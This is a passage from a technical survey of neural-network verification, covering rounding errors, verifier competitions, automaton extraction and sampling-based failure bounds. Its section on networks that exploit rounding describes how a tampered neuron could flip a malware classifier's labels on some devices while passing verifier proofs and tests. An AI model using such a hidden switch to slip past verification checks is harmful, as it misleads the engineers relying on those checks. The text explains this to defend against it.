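| 15 + 3 steps | 16 + 4 steps | 0.93749994 |
| 15 + 4 steps | 16 + 4 steps | 0.93750000 |

A drop of 0.00000006 is harmless in itself, but it makes a true statement about the function false for the code. Engineers ask for statements of this kind. For example, some of the properties Collins Aerospace contributed to the verification competition require a network's estimate to move in one direction as its inputs change. Someone has to analyse the whole implementation to find out whether small errors can add up to a serious one.

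### Networks that exploit rounding

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point errors can undermine proofs of robustness. They found an efficient way to search for inputs on which a trained network violates a robustness claim made by a complete verifier. They also built networks for which CROWN, an incomplete verifier and a forerunner of α,β-CROWN, gives wrong results.

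Some complete verifiers rely on optimisation software, which also rounds. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) exploited this rounding to craft networks whose actual robustness differed from what the verifier computed.

A verifier that handles its own rounding correctly would resist that attack, but an attacker can also exploit the rounding on the device. Above 16,777,216, or 2²⁴, the 32-bit format can't represent odd numbers. Suppose a neuron computes

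16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216.

A device that works from left to right loses the 1 in the first addition and gets 0, while a device that subtracts the large numbers first gets 1, the exact answer. An attacker could connect this neuron to the output of a malware classifier so that the classifier works normally when the neuron outputs 1 and swaps "harmless" and "malicious" when it outputs 0.

In exact arithmetic the neuron always gives 1, so a verifier could correctly prove that the classifier is robust. Tests on a device that subtracts first would find nothing wrong either. The swapped answers would appear only on devices that work from left to right. On a device that adds in BFloat16, 256 is already large enough to absorb a 1, so numbers this large, which might arouse suspicion, aren't needed.

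I think this is the most serious problem for security. Accidental rounding errors mostly affect borderline cases, but a deliberate switch can change the answer to any input, so a proof in exact arithmetic is weak protection against a supplier who may have tampered with the network.

### Disputed counterexamples in the competition

Rounding also causes disputes even without an attacker. The organisers of the 2025 verification competition ran every reported counterexample on their own machines. Kaulen and colleagues found that some inputs violated the property on one kind of hardware but not another, a problem they had not noticed in earlier years.

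They published two sets of scores. Under the strict rule, a counterexample counted only if it violated the property on the organisers' machine. Under the tolerant rule, it could miss by up to one millionth. The choice affected how many proofs counted as correct in the regular track:

| Tool | Accepted proofs, strict | Accepted proofs, tolerant | Incorrect results, strict | Incorrect results, tolerant |
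|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,493 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,370 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,072 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 908 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 810 | 810 | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 747 | 728 | 0 | 19 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 740 | 55 | 437 |

For every tool, the increase in incorrect results equals the drop in accepted proofs. Those proofs may still be correct. In the example network, the input (1, 0) gives y = 1, which satisfies Property A. The tolerant rule would still accept this input as a counterexample because the output is close enough to a violation, so a correct proof of Property A would count as an error.

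SobolBox's errors come instead from estimating the range of outputs from samples. Its developer calls its claims that a property holds "high-confidence but unsound". The counts for all tools also include cases where a tool reported a violation without supplying a counterexample.

Ladner and colleagues describe a compromise for 2026. A counterexample's input had to satisfy the property's conditions exactly, and the organisers ran each network with one fixed version of the software. A counterexample that missed the output limit by up to 0.0001 still earned full points, but it could no longer cause another tool's proof to be counted as an error. Two tools could therefore earn points for opposite answers to the same question. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule makes borderline results reproducible but does not settle which answer is right on other implementations.

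The 2026 results still included many errors or missing counterexamples: 955 for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, ten for ACT, two for SobolBox, and one each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. The other five tools had none. Agate was an early prototype, and a last-minute bug in the code that prepared its counterexamples made many of them invalid. A tool lost 150 points for each wrong answer, as many as it earned for 15 correct ones, so developers had a strong reason to avoid guessing.

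### Testing verifiers with hidden failures

A clean record in the competition is limited evidence that a verifier is sound, because a false proof counts as correct until another tool refutes it. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every question about the vision transformers. Nobody had a counterexample, but the result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

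In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) made such false proofs detectable by building networks with planted counterexamples. They took a set of correctly labelled inputs and, for half of them, chose a random point within the allowed change and a random wrong label for that point. They then trained each network to give the wrong label at each planted point and to resist the usual attacks everywhere else.

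These aims conflict, because an attack can easily find the planted point if the network is too confident in the wrong label. Zhou and colleagues therefore required only a small margin in favour of that label. Training against a new attack also tended to undo the network's resistance to earlier ones, so they kept the most recent attacks for each input and trained against all of them together.

After training, they discarded any planted point that a stronger attack could find or that the network labelled correctly. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. They kept the inputs without planted points in the benchmark so that a developer couldn't assume every property was false. A verifier that reports a proof of a property with a planted counterexample must have a fault.

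The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Some of its creators also work on α,β-CROWN, so they reported a fault in their own tool. A good result on the benchmark doesn't prove that a verifier is sound. A tool that runs out of time on every question gives no wrong answers, and a bug may affect only types of network that the benchmark doesn't contain. The 2025 competition used a version in which every property was false, which made it easier for a tool to pass without checking the properties.

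### Ways to cover the rounding

A verifier can make its own calculations safe by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness, but in 2026 they limited the claim to ordinary processors. It does not cover the calculations that PyRAT runs on graphics processors for speed.

Even a verifier that rounds carefully may miss the deployed network's output if it does the arithmetic in a different order. In the attacker's neuron, a verifier that works from left to right gets limits of 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 after the first addition, and 0 and 2 at the end, which cover both possible answers, 0 and 1. A verifier that subtracts first gets exactly 1 and misses the 0 that a left-to-right device would produce.

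A safety margin can cover every order of addition. If a neuron adds n products of weights and inputs in the 32-bit format, the rounding error is at most about

n × 2⁻²⁴ × (the sum of the products' absolute values).

For the neuron with ten weights of 0.1, this gives 0.0000006, about six times the error in the program that adds one term at a time. For the attacker's neuron, it gives about 6, far more than the correct output of 1, so the calculation would reveal the danger. Engineers can carry such errors through the remaining layers and prove a property with a stricter limit to allow for them.

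However, worst-case errors grow with the number of inputs and layers, and the required margin may become too large to be useful. A proof with a margin also cannot establish a property if the program's output reaches the property's bound. For example, Property A is true of the C program, but such a proof cannot establish it because y reaches 1.

Engineers can instead fix the order of operations, the number format and the maths library, and verify that exact computation. Manino and colleagues tested CORE-MATH, a library of functions that use formally verified algorithms and return correctly rounded results. With such a library, an exponential gives the same answer on every device. But CORE-MATH has no square root, and its 32-bit sine and cosine use 128-bit arithmetic, which most software verifiers don't support. Fixing the order also rules out some of the fastest ways to run a network, and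 the proof no longer applies if an update changes the order. For now, software verifiers can check such code only for very small networks.

Another option is to run the network on integers. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as the total fits in the available bits. Converting a trained network to integers changes its outputs, so the proof has to be about the converted network.

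### Proofs that another program can check

None of these measures protects against a bug in the verifier. When a verifier reports that no counterexample exists, it usually provides no evidence. A proof-producing verifier also outputs the steps of its proof, and a much simpler program, the checker, confirms them.

For Property A, the proof could consist of the two inequalities from the linear relaxation and the instruction to add them. The checker confirms that each inequality holds for z between −1 and 1, adds them using exact fractions, and gets y ≤ 1. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the inequalities. If the verifier split the problem into cases, the checker also confirms that the cases cover every input and that each one has a valid proof. The checker is small enough that researchers can realistically prove it correct in a proof assistant.

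Producing proofs adds work for the verifier and creates a large amount of output, since a proof with a million cases needs an argument for each. Zhou and colleagues also note that proof production works only for the verifier it was built for, so it can't be used to test the many tools that produce no proofs. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues called mandatory proofs a longer-term goal for the competition, and Ladner and colleagues repeated this in 2026.

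A checker would catch the kind of attack that Zombori and colleagues used, because the checker doesn't depend on the verifier's rounding. If the proof is about exact arithmetic, the checker would not catch the switch hidden in the malware classifier, because the proof is correct. For the proof to also hold for the network as it runs on the device, it has to include bounds on the device's rounding errors, and the checker has to confirm those bounds.

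## Can a finite-state model be extracted from a network?

The proofs described so far concern networks with a fixed number of inputs, but a recurrent network can read sequences of any length. Engineers can unroll a recurrent network into an ordinary one for sequences of, say, 20 symbols, but a proof about the unrolled network does not cover sequences of 21. A proof for every length needs a single model that handles them all, and the simplest is a finite automaton.

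### Checking sequences of every length

An automaton with two states, "even" and "odd", can accept exactly the strings of a's and b's that have an even number of a's. It starts in "even". Each a switches the state and each b leaves it unchanged. The automaton accepts a string if it is in "even" after reading the whole string.

Suppose the requirement is that no accepted string contains exactly one a. A model checker, a tool that explores every state a system can reach, runs this automaton alongside another that records whether the string so far contains no a, one a or several. Only four combinations can occur: even and none, odd and one, even and several, odd and several. The forbidden combination, even and one, is not among them, so the requirement holds for strings of every length.

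An automaton can express many requirements about sequences. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that recognises valid XML documents, in which opening and closing tags mark the parts of a text. One requirement is that a matching closing tag eventually follows every opening tag. As with any surrogate, a proof about an extracted automaton applies to the network only if the two agree on every relevant input.

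### Learning an automaton from a network's answers

L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, needs only a network's outputs, whereas the MIPS method needed access to its hidden states. L* uses two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a particular string, which can be done by running the network. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on all strings, and must return a counterexample if it does not.

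Suppose we have trained a network to accept strings with an even number of a's. L* records the network's outputs in a table. The upper part of the table contains strings that lead to different states, and the lower part contains the same strings followed by one more letter.

At first, the upper part contains only the empty string, which the network accepts. The lower part contains a, which it rejects, and b, which it accepts. No string in the upper part has the verdict "reject", so L* moves a to the upper part and adds its extensions, aa and ab:

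| String | Verdict | Part of the table |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | upper |
| a | reject | upper |
| b | accept | lower |
| aa | accept | lower |
| ab | reject | lower |

Every verdict in the lower part now also occurs in the upper part, so L* can build an automaton. The empty string and *a* become its two states. Adding an *a* to the empty string gives "reject", so *a* leads from the first state to the second. The verdict for *aa* shows that another *a* leads back, and the verdicts for *b* and *ab* show that *b* leaves the state unchanged. After five membership queries, L* has found the automaton described above.

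These five strings have at most two letters, but the automaton predicts the network's verdict on every string. If the network also rejected every string containing bb, the table would look the same. An equivalence query should then return a counterexample such as bb. L* would add a column to the table showing the network's verdict on each string with b added to the end. The empty string and b would have different entries in this column, because the network accepts b but rejects bb, so they could no longer share a state.

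If an automaton for the network's behaviour exists and every query gets a correct answer, L* finds the smallest one in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. The equivalence query is hard to answer because running the network classifies only one string at a time, and there are infinitely many strings.

Mayr (2019), in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*, gives several reasons against learning an automaton from the training data rather than from the network. For example, the data may not be available, and finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed set of examples is NP-complete. For verification, a more basic objection is that such an automaton would leave out any mistakes the network made in generalising from the data.

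### Comparing the automaton with internal states

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) replaces the equivalence query with an approximate comparison. The method divides the network's possible internal states into regions and treats each region as one state of a second, rougher automaton. It explores this automaton and the one from L* together, starting with the shortest strings.

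Suppose the internal state of our example network is a single number, close to 1 after an even number of a's and close to −1 after an odd number. At first, all possible values belong to one region. The empty string and the string a both lead to this region, but they lead to different states of the L* automaton, "even" and "odd" respectively, so the region corresponds to two states.

To resolve the conflict, the method looks for a continuation that the L* automaton accepts from one state and rejects from the other. Here it can use the empty continuation, because the automaton accepts the empty string and rejects a. It then runs both strings through the network, which gives the same results. The region was therefore too large, so the method splits it in two. If the network had disagreed with the automaton on either string, that string would have been a counterexample. The method repeats the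 exploration until no conflicts remain or it runs out of time.

Every counterexample found in this way is real, because the network has processed that exact string. But finding no conflicts does not prove that the automaton and the network agree, because the method follows only one internal state from each region, and another state in the same region may behave differently later. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee agreement.

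*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses a simpler method to extract an automaton from a recurrent network trained to track whether its input so far contains an even or odd number of 1s. Each distinct internal state of the network becomes a state of the automaton, and the network's calculations determine the transitions. This works when the network keeps returning to the same few internal states.

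### Perfect test scores and hidden mistakes

Weiss and colleagues first tested their method on the Tomita languages, seven simple sets of strings that researchers often use as a benchmark. The method found the correct automaton for each network in under two seconds. They also trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata with five or ten states. In 36 cases, the extraction finished with exactly the automaton used for training. In one case, it stopped too early and accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

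The method was also good at finding mistakes. Three of the networks had scored 100% on both their training data and 2,000 test strings, yet all three had learned something different from the intended task:

| Task | Training strings | A string the network wrongly accepted | States in the last automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple e-mail addresses | 40,000 | 25.net | 134 |
| The digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters anywhere | 20,000 | aca11 | 118 |
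| Lists in the data format JSON | 20,000 | a list with no closing bracket | 441 |

For the digits, L* proposed the correct seven-state automaton after 9.5 seconds. After another 85 seconds, the comparison with the internal states produced the counterexample aca11, which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. The extraction continued until the 400-second time limit, and the automaton grew to 118 states because the network's behaviour was much more complicated than the task.

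The test strings came from the same source as the training strings, so the perfect scores were correct for strings of that kind. Random sampling was also a poor way to find the mistakes. When Weiss and colleagues ran L* on the e-mail network with random sampling in place of their comparison, it found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the one they had supplied at the start.

Other researchers have replaced L* with different search methods. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) reports that merging the states of a larger automaton reliably recovered the smallest automaton for six of the seven Tomita languages. For the other, it succeeded in three of five runs.

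### Automata from transformers

A transformer has no internal state that it updates after each symbol, because its attention heads can access the whole sequence. In place of such a state, *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) uses the numbers that the transformer computes just before its output. The extracted Moore machines are finite automata whose states can have any kind of label, not just "accept" or "reject".

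They trained 21 very small transformers, three for each of seven languages, on sequences of 32 symbols. The extraction recovered the intended machine from 19 of them, usually in a fraction of a second.

Two of these 19 cases show why the approximate equivalence query is a problem. The transformers had learned to tell whether a sequence contained an odd number of 1s, which is essentially our example with a's and b's. They made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average, and at the end of 100-symbol sequences they were right only about half the time. For two of the three transformers, the extraction still returned the correct two-state machine for the task. At the end of the long sequences, the machines extracted for this task matched the transformers only 49.6% of the time on average.

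The search ended before it reached strings long enough to expose the difference. A few random strings of 100 symbols would probably have exposed it. But random sampling missed the e-mail network's mistakes, so neither approach is consistently better.

The extraction did explain another kind of failure. Adriaensen and Maene trained some transformers only on strings they should accept. For the language of strings consisting entirely of 1s, this training data contains no 0s, so it doesn't show that a 0 makes a string invalid. The extracted machines lacked the state for invalid strings and matched the transformers' answers on every test sequence for this language.

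### Replacing the equivalence query with random samples

Angluin also proposed answering equivalence queries with random strings. If the automaton and the network agree on enough of them, L* stops. Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, applied this idea to neural networks. According to Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, the i-th equivalence query needs at least

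(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

strings. For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and i = 1, this is 100 × (2.996 + 0.693) = 368.9, so 369 strings are enough. The tenth query needs 993. The number rises because every query gives a wrong automaton another chance to pass by luck. The formula limits that chance to δ/2 for the first query, δ/4 for the second and so on, which together never exceed δ.

If the automaton passes, it has a PAC guarantee. With at least 95% confidence, the automaton and the network disagree on at most 1% of strings from the distribution the sample came from. If a model checker then proves a property of the automaton, the network violates that property on at most 1% of such strings, with the same confidence.

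The guarantee does not identify the strings in the 1%, and it may be of little use if the distribution is unsuitable. Suppose a network recognises e-mail addresses perfectly, and we compare it with an automaton on random strings of the 38 symbols that Weiss and colleagues used. Only about one long string in two million ends in ".com", and other valid endings are also rare. A useless automaton that rejects everything would almost certainly agree with the network on all 369 strings, and the guarantee would still be correct.

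Random sampling can also miss failures on long strings. Khmelnitsky and colleagues generate random strings by stopping with a fixed probability before each new symbol. If that probability is 10%, fewer than three strings in 100,000 have 100 symbols or more. A sample of 369 has about a 1% chance of including one, so a network could fail on every string that long without affecting the result. Engineers can choose a distribution with longer strings, but *Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata via Q-Learning* (2025) notes that high accuracy may require extensive testing.

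### When no small automaton exists

Some behaviour needs infinitely many states. A program that recognises balanced brackets has to wait for three closing brackets after reading three opening ones, and for four after reading four, so it needs a separate state for each number of open brackets. Two beginnings of a string are equivalent if every continuation leads to the same verdict for both. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) explains that, by the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a finite automaton exists exactly when there are finitely many classes of equivalent beginnings.

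Weiss and colleagues observed this in practice. They trained two networks on strings with brackets nested up to 11 deep. Each automaton that L* proposed was correct up to a certain depth, and each counterexample added one more level. With their method, both automata reached depth 8 before the extraction ran out of time, compared with only depths 2 and 3 with random sampling. One of the last counterexamples was an unbalanced string that the network accepted, so the network hadn't learned the general rule either.

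Even when a finite automaton can capture a network's behaviour, it may need a very large number of states. For one type of bracket nested up to eight deep, ten states are enough, one for each depth from 0 to 8 and one for invalid strings. With two types of bracket, such as round and square, the automaton needs a separate state for each possible sequence of open brackets, which makes 512 states in total, including the one for invalid strings. At depth 20, it needs about two million. Mayr and Yovine therefore set a maximum number of states. If L* reaches this limit, it returns an automaton that failed its last equivalence query. Mayr and colleagues derive a weaker bound on this automaton's error from the number of sampled strings on which it disagreed with the network.

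Large alphabets are also a problem because the table needs a row for every combination of a state and a symbol. With 100 states, it needs 3,800 rows for 38 symbols and about five million for the 50,000 or so tokens of a typical language model. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024) therefore restricts what GPT-2 can generate and learns a probabilistic automaton for the restricted model.

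When the inputs are measurements instead of symbols, the alphabet is practically infinite. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) uses recorded runs, without any queries, to build a lattice automaton, which can handle such an alphabet. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) adapts L* to find a finite-state structure in recordings of a robot's camera images and movements. These methods handle more realistic inputs, but they still don't provide an exact equivalence query.

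### Why no general equivalence test exists

For many recurrent networks, an exact test of equivalence is impossible. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (2017) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of recurrent networks, whether they assign the same number to every string. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves the same when comparing a recurrent network with ReLUs to a probabilistic finite automaton.

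The proof uses a network that carries out one step of an arbitrary computer program for each symbol it reads. While the program is running, the network gives the string a 50% chance of ending and a 50% chance of continuing with another "a". An automaton with a single state can give the same probabilities. If the program ever stops, the network's probabilities change, so the network and the automaton are equivalent only if the program runs forever. Determining whether a program runs forever is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every program.

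Limiting the length of the strings makes the question decidable, but Marzouk and de la Higuera show that it is still at least as hard as every problem that computers can solve in exponential time, so no method can be fast in every case.

These results have limited practical force because the network in the proof stores the program's entire memory in numbers of unlimited precision. A real network whose internal state consists of 100 32-bit numbers has at most 2³²⁰⁰ states, so an equivalent finite automaton always exists, though it may be far too large to build.

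We can also answer a weaker question in principle, which is whether the probabilities that the network and the automaton assign to a string ever differ by more than 0.01. If each model's probabilities for all strings add up to 1, we can list strings until those on the list have a total probability of at least 99% under both models. No remaining string can have a probability above 1% under either model, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than 0.01, and we only have to compare the strings on the list. There may be far too many to list, however, and Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that a version of this problem with limited string lengths is NP-hard even for networks with low-precision numbers.

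### Finding faults with an imperfect automaton

An automaton that is too inaccurate for a proof can still help find faults, because engineers can run each suspected fault on the network. Khmelnitsky and colleagues designed their method to find faults this way. They check every automaton that L* proposes against the required property, without waiting for L* to finish. If the model checker finds a string that the automaton accepts but the property forbids, they run that string on the network. If the network accepts it too, they have found a fault. Otherwise, L* uses the string to improve the automaton. If an automaton satisfies the property, they compare it with the network on random strings.

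They compared their method with two alternatives on 138 properties of 30 networks, allowing ten minutes for each property:

| Method | Properties with a fault found | Average time | Average length of the failing string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 seconds | 111 |
| Extracting an automaton first, then checking it | 30 | 444 seconds | 7 |
| Checking every proposed automaton | 109 | 21 seconds | 11 |

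Random testing found the most faults, so finding them does not require an automaton. But the failing strings found using automata were much shorter, which makes the faults easier to understand. In another experiment, seven networks were trained to recognise chains of contacts between people, as in tracing an infection. The combined method found a fault in every network in less than half a second on average, using automata with only two states. Each failing string named just two people, so it identified a pair that the network had wrongly treated as being in contact.

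Mayr and colleagues learn an automaton only for the network's violations, the strings that the network accepts but the property forbids. If the violations are few or simple, this automaton can be small even when one for the whole network would be huge. If the automaton accepts nothing and passes the sampled equivalence query, violations are probably rare. If it accepts any string, the network certainly violates the property, because L* creates an accepting state only after a membership query has confirmed a violation.

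An automaton can also show that several failures have a common cause. One of the networks that Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested wrongly accepted the string abcee. In the extracted automaton, the letters abce formed a loop, which suggested that repeating them would not change the result. They repeated abce from 1 to 100 times, adding a final e each time, and the network wrongly accepted all 100 strings. An automatic version of this search found similar patterns for 81 of the 109 faults.

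## What can be guaranteed from a sample of real inputs?

Testing on random strings can put an upper bound on how often an extracted automaton and a network disagree. Engineers can use the same calculation without an automaton. They run the network on a sample of real inputs and check each output, which gives an upper bound on how often the network fails in use.

### What a run without failures proves

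Suppose a network fails on a share p of the inputs it meets in use, and engineers draw n inputs independently from the operational distribution. Each input passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). If p were larger than ln(1/δ)/n, this probability would be below δ. Engineers who see no failures can therefore state, with confidence 1 − δ, that

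p ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

For 95% confidence, ln(1/0.05) is about 3, so the limit is roughly 3/n. The 95% describes the test, which a network with a higher failure rate would pass at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a network that passed has a 95% chance of having a failure rate within the limit. That chance also depends on how many of the networks people submit to the test are bad.

If 1,000 samples drawn uniformly from the square all satisfy Property B, y ≤ 0.99, they certify a failure rate below 0.3%. The true rate is 0.01%, because the failing inputs form two tiny triangles in opposite corners. The chance that 1,000 samples miss both triangles is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. Testers would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of hitting either triangle.

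Certifying with 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million takes ln(100) × 1,000,000, or about 4.6 million, samples with no failures. Raising the confidence to 99.99% only doubles the number of samples, but certifying a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many.

### Estimating a rate when some inputs fail

Most useful networks fail now and then, and engineers want to know how often. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, guarantees that the observed failure rate is within t of the true one, with confidence 1 − δ, if

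n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2t²).

For a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 18,400 samples. A margin of 0.001 requires 100 times as many. Because the formula has to cover failure rates near 50%, which are the hardest to estimate, it requires more samples than necessary when failures are rare. From 1,000 samples with no failures, its one-sided version gives an upper limit of 3.9% on the failure rate, compared with 0.3% from the zero-failure bound.

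Neither formula includes the size of the network, because each test either passes or fails and the probability of any sequence of results depends only on p. The six-weight example and VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, therefore need the same number of samples for the same claim. If engineers test on the device itself, the result also covers the device's rounding and the code that prepares the inputs.

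### Testing one network and predicting what training will produce

These bounds apply to a finished network and a fresh sample. PAC learning theory tries to answer a harder question, which is how well a training procedure's result will perform on new inputs when the same examples also guided the training. Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, start from a classical bound of this kind. If training could have produced any of M networks, then with confidence 1 − δ

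true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln(M/δ)/(2n)).

The bound includes M because, among many networks, one may do well on the sample by luck, and training tends to pick it. The bound therefore has to hold for all M networks at once. The example's six weights, stored as 32-bit numbers, allow 2¹⁹² different networks, so a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence requires about 680,000 samples. A network with 170,000 parameters requires about 19 billion. If the network is fixed before sampling, M is 1 and about 15,000 samples are enough for a network of either size.

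Newer versions of the theory avoid counting every possible network, but Walker and Lomuscio consider their results still too loose to predict much about a deployed model. A safety claim is usually better based on a sample that plays no part in training. Using that sample to choose between networks also weakens the guarantee. If engineers test 20 versions on the same 1,000 inputs and keep one that never failed, M is 20 and the zero-failure limit doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%.

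### Using proofs to save samples

Walker and Lomuscio's contribution is to combine sampling with verification. If a verifier has proved that the network makes no mistakes in some region, failures can occur only outside it, and the bound gets tighter as the region covers more of the operational distribution.

Property B shows how large the gain can be. If neither input exceeds 0.99, the linear relaxation used for Property A proves y ≤ 0.99. This region covers 98.01% of the square, so testers can draw all 1,000 samples from the remaining 1.99%, where one input in 199 fails. This raises their chance of finding a failure from 10% to more than 99%.

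For images the gain is usually negligible, because the regions that verifiers can handle are so small. Walker and Lomuscio also assume that engineers know what share of real inputs falls in the verified region, and they leave the practical details of estimating it to future work. In the example this share is a simple area, but for camera images engineers would have to estimate it from another sample.

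### Estimating the chance of new behaviour

A fuzzer's coverage records contain more information than passes and failures. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to use such records while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. Their estimator gives the probability that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen before:

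(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

If the observations are shuffled, the last one differs in kind from all the others exactly when its kind occurs only once in the sample. The share of observations whose kind occurs only once therefore estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. For example, if 1,000 inputs take 12 different paths through a program and three of those paths occur once, the estimated chance that the next input takes a new path is 3/1,000, or 0.3%.

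Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this idea to software testing by treating paths as species and test inputs as sampled animals. In one example, the estimated probability of a new path fell from 7 in a million after 12 hours of fuzzing to 0.8 in a million after a day. Because an undiscovered bug would itself be a new kind of behaviour, the paper uses this estimate as an upper limit on the *residual risk*, the probability that the next input reveals a bug when none has appeared so far.

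The limit can be very loose because one input usually runs many pieces of code, and the estimator, in its usual form for testing, counts each piece separately. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes a program in which the first input covers 23 blocks of code. Each block has occurred once in one run, so the estimated "probability" is 23. The 100th input enters a rarely used part of the program with about a thousand blocks, and the estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21.

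Their remedy is to count the inputs that reached at least one block that no other input reached. In the example, three of the 100 inputs did, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight widely used programs, the median error was about one-fifth of the old estimator's. For the database SQLite, the probability of reaching new code fell below one in a thousand after about six minutes. A tester waiting for that threshold would have stopped after seven minutes using the new estimate and after almost six hours using the old one.

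Predicting bugs is harder than predicting new code. On four programs with bugs that Lee and Böhme could find by fuzzing, even the new estimates were on average about 40 to 350 times the true risk. These overestimates err on the safe side, but they are a poor measure of how dangerous the software is.

The calculation also assumes that the probability of each kind of input stays the same. Fuzzers break this assumption when they create new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that with these fuzzers, the chance of discovering a specific error rises during the test, so they designed estimators that correct for this. When Lee and Böhme tested one of these estimators, its estimates were too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program, which could lead a tester to stop far too early.

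### Estimating the chance of reaching a bad state

Engineers often care about one particular event, such as a failed assertion. Lee and Böhme (2023), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis*, estimate the probability that an input leads to it. Counting alone gives zero if the event has not yet occurred, so they use Laplace smoothing. After c occurrences in n runs, the estimate is

(c + 2)/(n + 4).

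For Property B, 1,000 samples with no failures give an estimated failure rate of 2/1,004, or 0.2%. This is a reasonable guess for an event not yet seen, but unlike the zero-failure bound of 0.3%, it has no confidence level.

Lee and Böhme compared Laplace smoothing with two tools that calculate the probability from the source code, using 32 Java programs with an average of 35 lines. Laplace smoothing succeeded on all 32, while the two tools succeeded on 15 and 17. The tools failed on loops, non-linear arithmetic and integer overflow. In one program, Lee and Böhme replaced the constant 3 with a call to an outside script that returns 3. Both tools then gave a 25% probability to an assertion failure that could not happen, but sampling still worked. A call to a neural network would cause a similar problem, since these tools can't use its weights.

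The score of 32 out of 32 somewhat overstates how well sampling did. In 12 of the programs, the true probability was zero or almost zero, and an estimate of one in a million counted as a success. One of the tools that read the source code also succeeded on 11 of those 12, in several cases with an answer of exactly zero, which sampling cannot give however long it runs.

For larger programs, Lee and Böhme's estimator uses the program's structure. A statement deep inside a program can run only after the conditions leading to it hold. Suppose all 1,000 inputs reach one "if" statement and only three reach another, and no input has taken the "true" branch of either. Plain Laplace smoothing gives both "true" branches the same probability. The structure-aware estimator multiplies the probability of reaching the "if" by the smoothed probability of taking the branch. This gives 1 × 2/1,004, or 0.2%,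 for the first and 0.003 × 2/7, or 0.09%, for the second. If the target lies further on, the estimator divides the probability equally among the possible next steps.

On ten programs with up to 45,000 lines, they gave each estimator a tenth of the samples that one would expect to need to reach the target once. The results were typically off by these factors:

| Estimator | Typical error |
|---|---|
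| Structure-aware | 8 times |
| Laplace | 19 times |
| Good–Turing | 257 times |

The samples were simulated from the average results of many fuzzing runs, so real samples would vary more. An error of a factor of eight is impressive for an event that has never occurred. It may be good enough to decide where to test next, but it is too large for a safety certificate.

### What would count as a behaviour of a network?

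Lee and Böhme's structure-aware estimator has little structure to use in a network. In the C version of the example, every input reaches the assertion and none of the 1,000 samples violates it. The estimate is therefore 1 × 2/1,004, the same as an estimate that ignores the structure.

Good–Turing estimation needs a list of possible behaviours, and lines of code are a bad choice. Every line runs on every input, so after two inputs no line has run exactly once. The estimated probability of new behaviour is then zero, even though the network violates Property B.

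We could instead treat each combination of ReLU outcomes as a behaviour. In the example, the two common combinations appear within a few samples, and the failures occur inside them, so the estimate again drops to zero. In the image network with 300 ReLUs described earlier, almost every image might produce a new combination. The estimate would then stay close to 100%, which would be correct but useless.

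Grouping the example's outputs into steps of 0.01 works better. After 1,000 samples, about five groups will have occurred exactly once, which gives an estimate of 0.5%. This safely covers the true failure rate of 0.01%, because outputs above 0.99 form their own group. But the zero-failure bound already gave a tighter 0.3% without any groups.

For a pedestrian detector, engineers could group images by weather, lighting and distance, or by similar values inside the network. A missed pedestrian may belong to a group that the sample already contains, so the Good–Turing estimate would not give an upper bound on the failure rate. It could still show whether the sample is missing many kinds of scene that occur in use, so it is more useful for planning tests than for certifying a network.

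### Why testing can't certify the most critical systems

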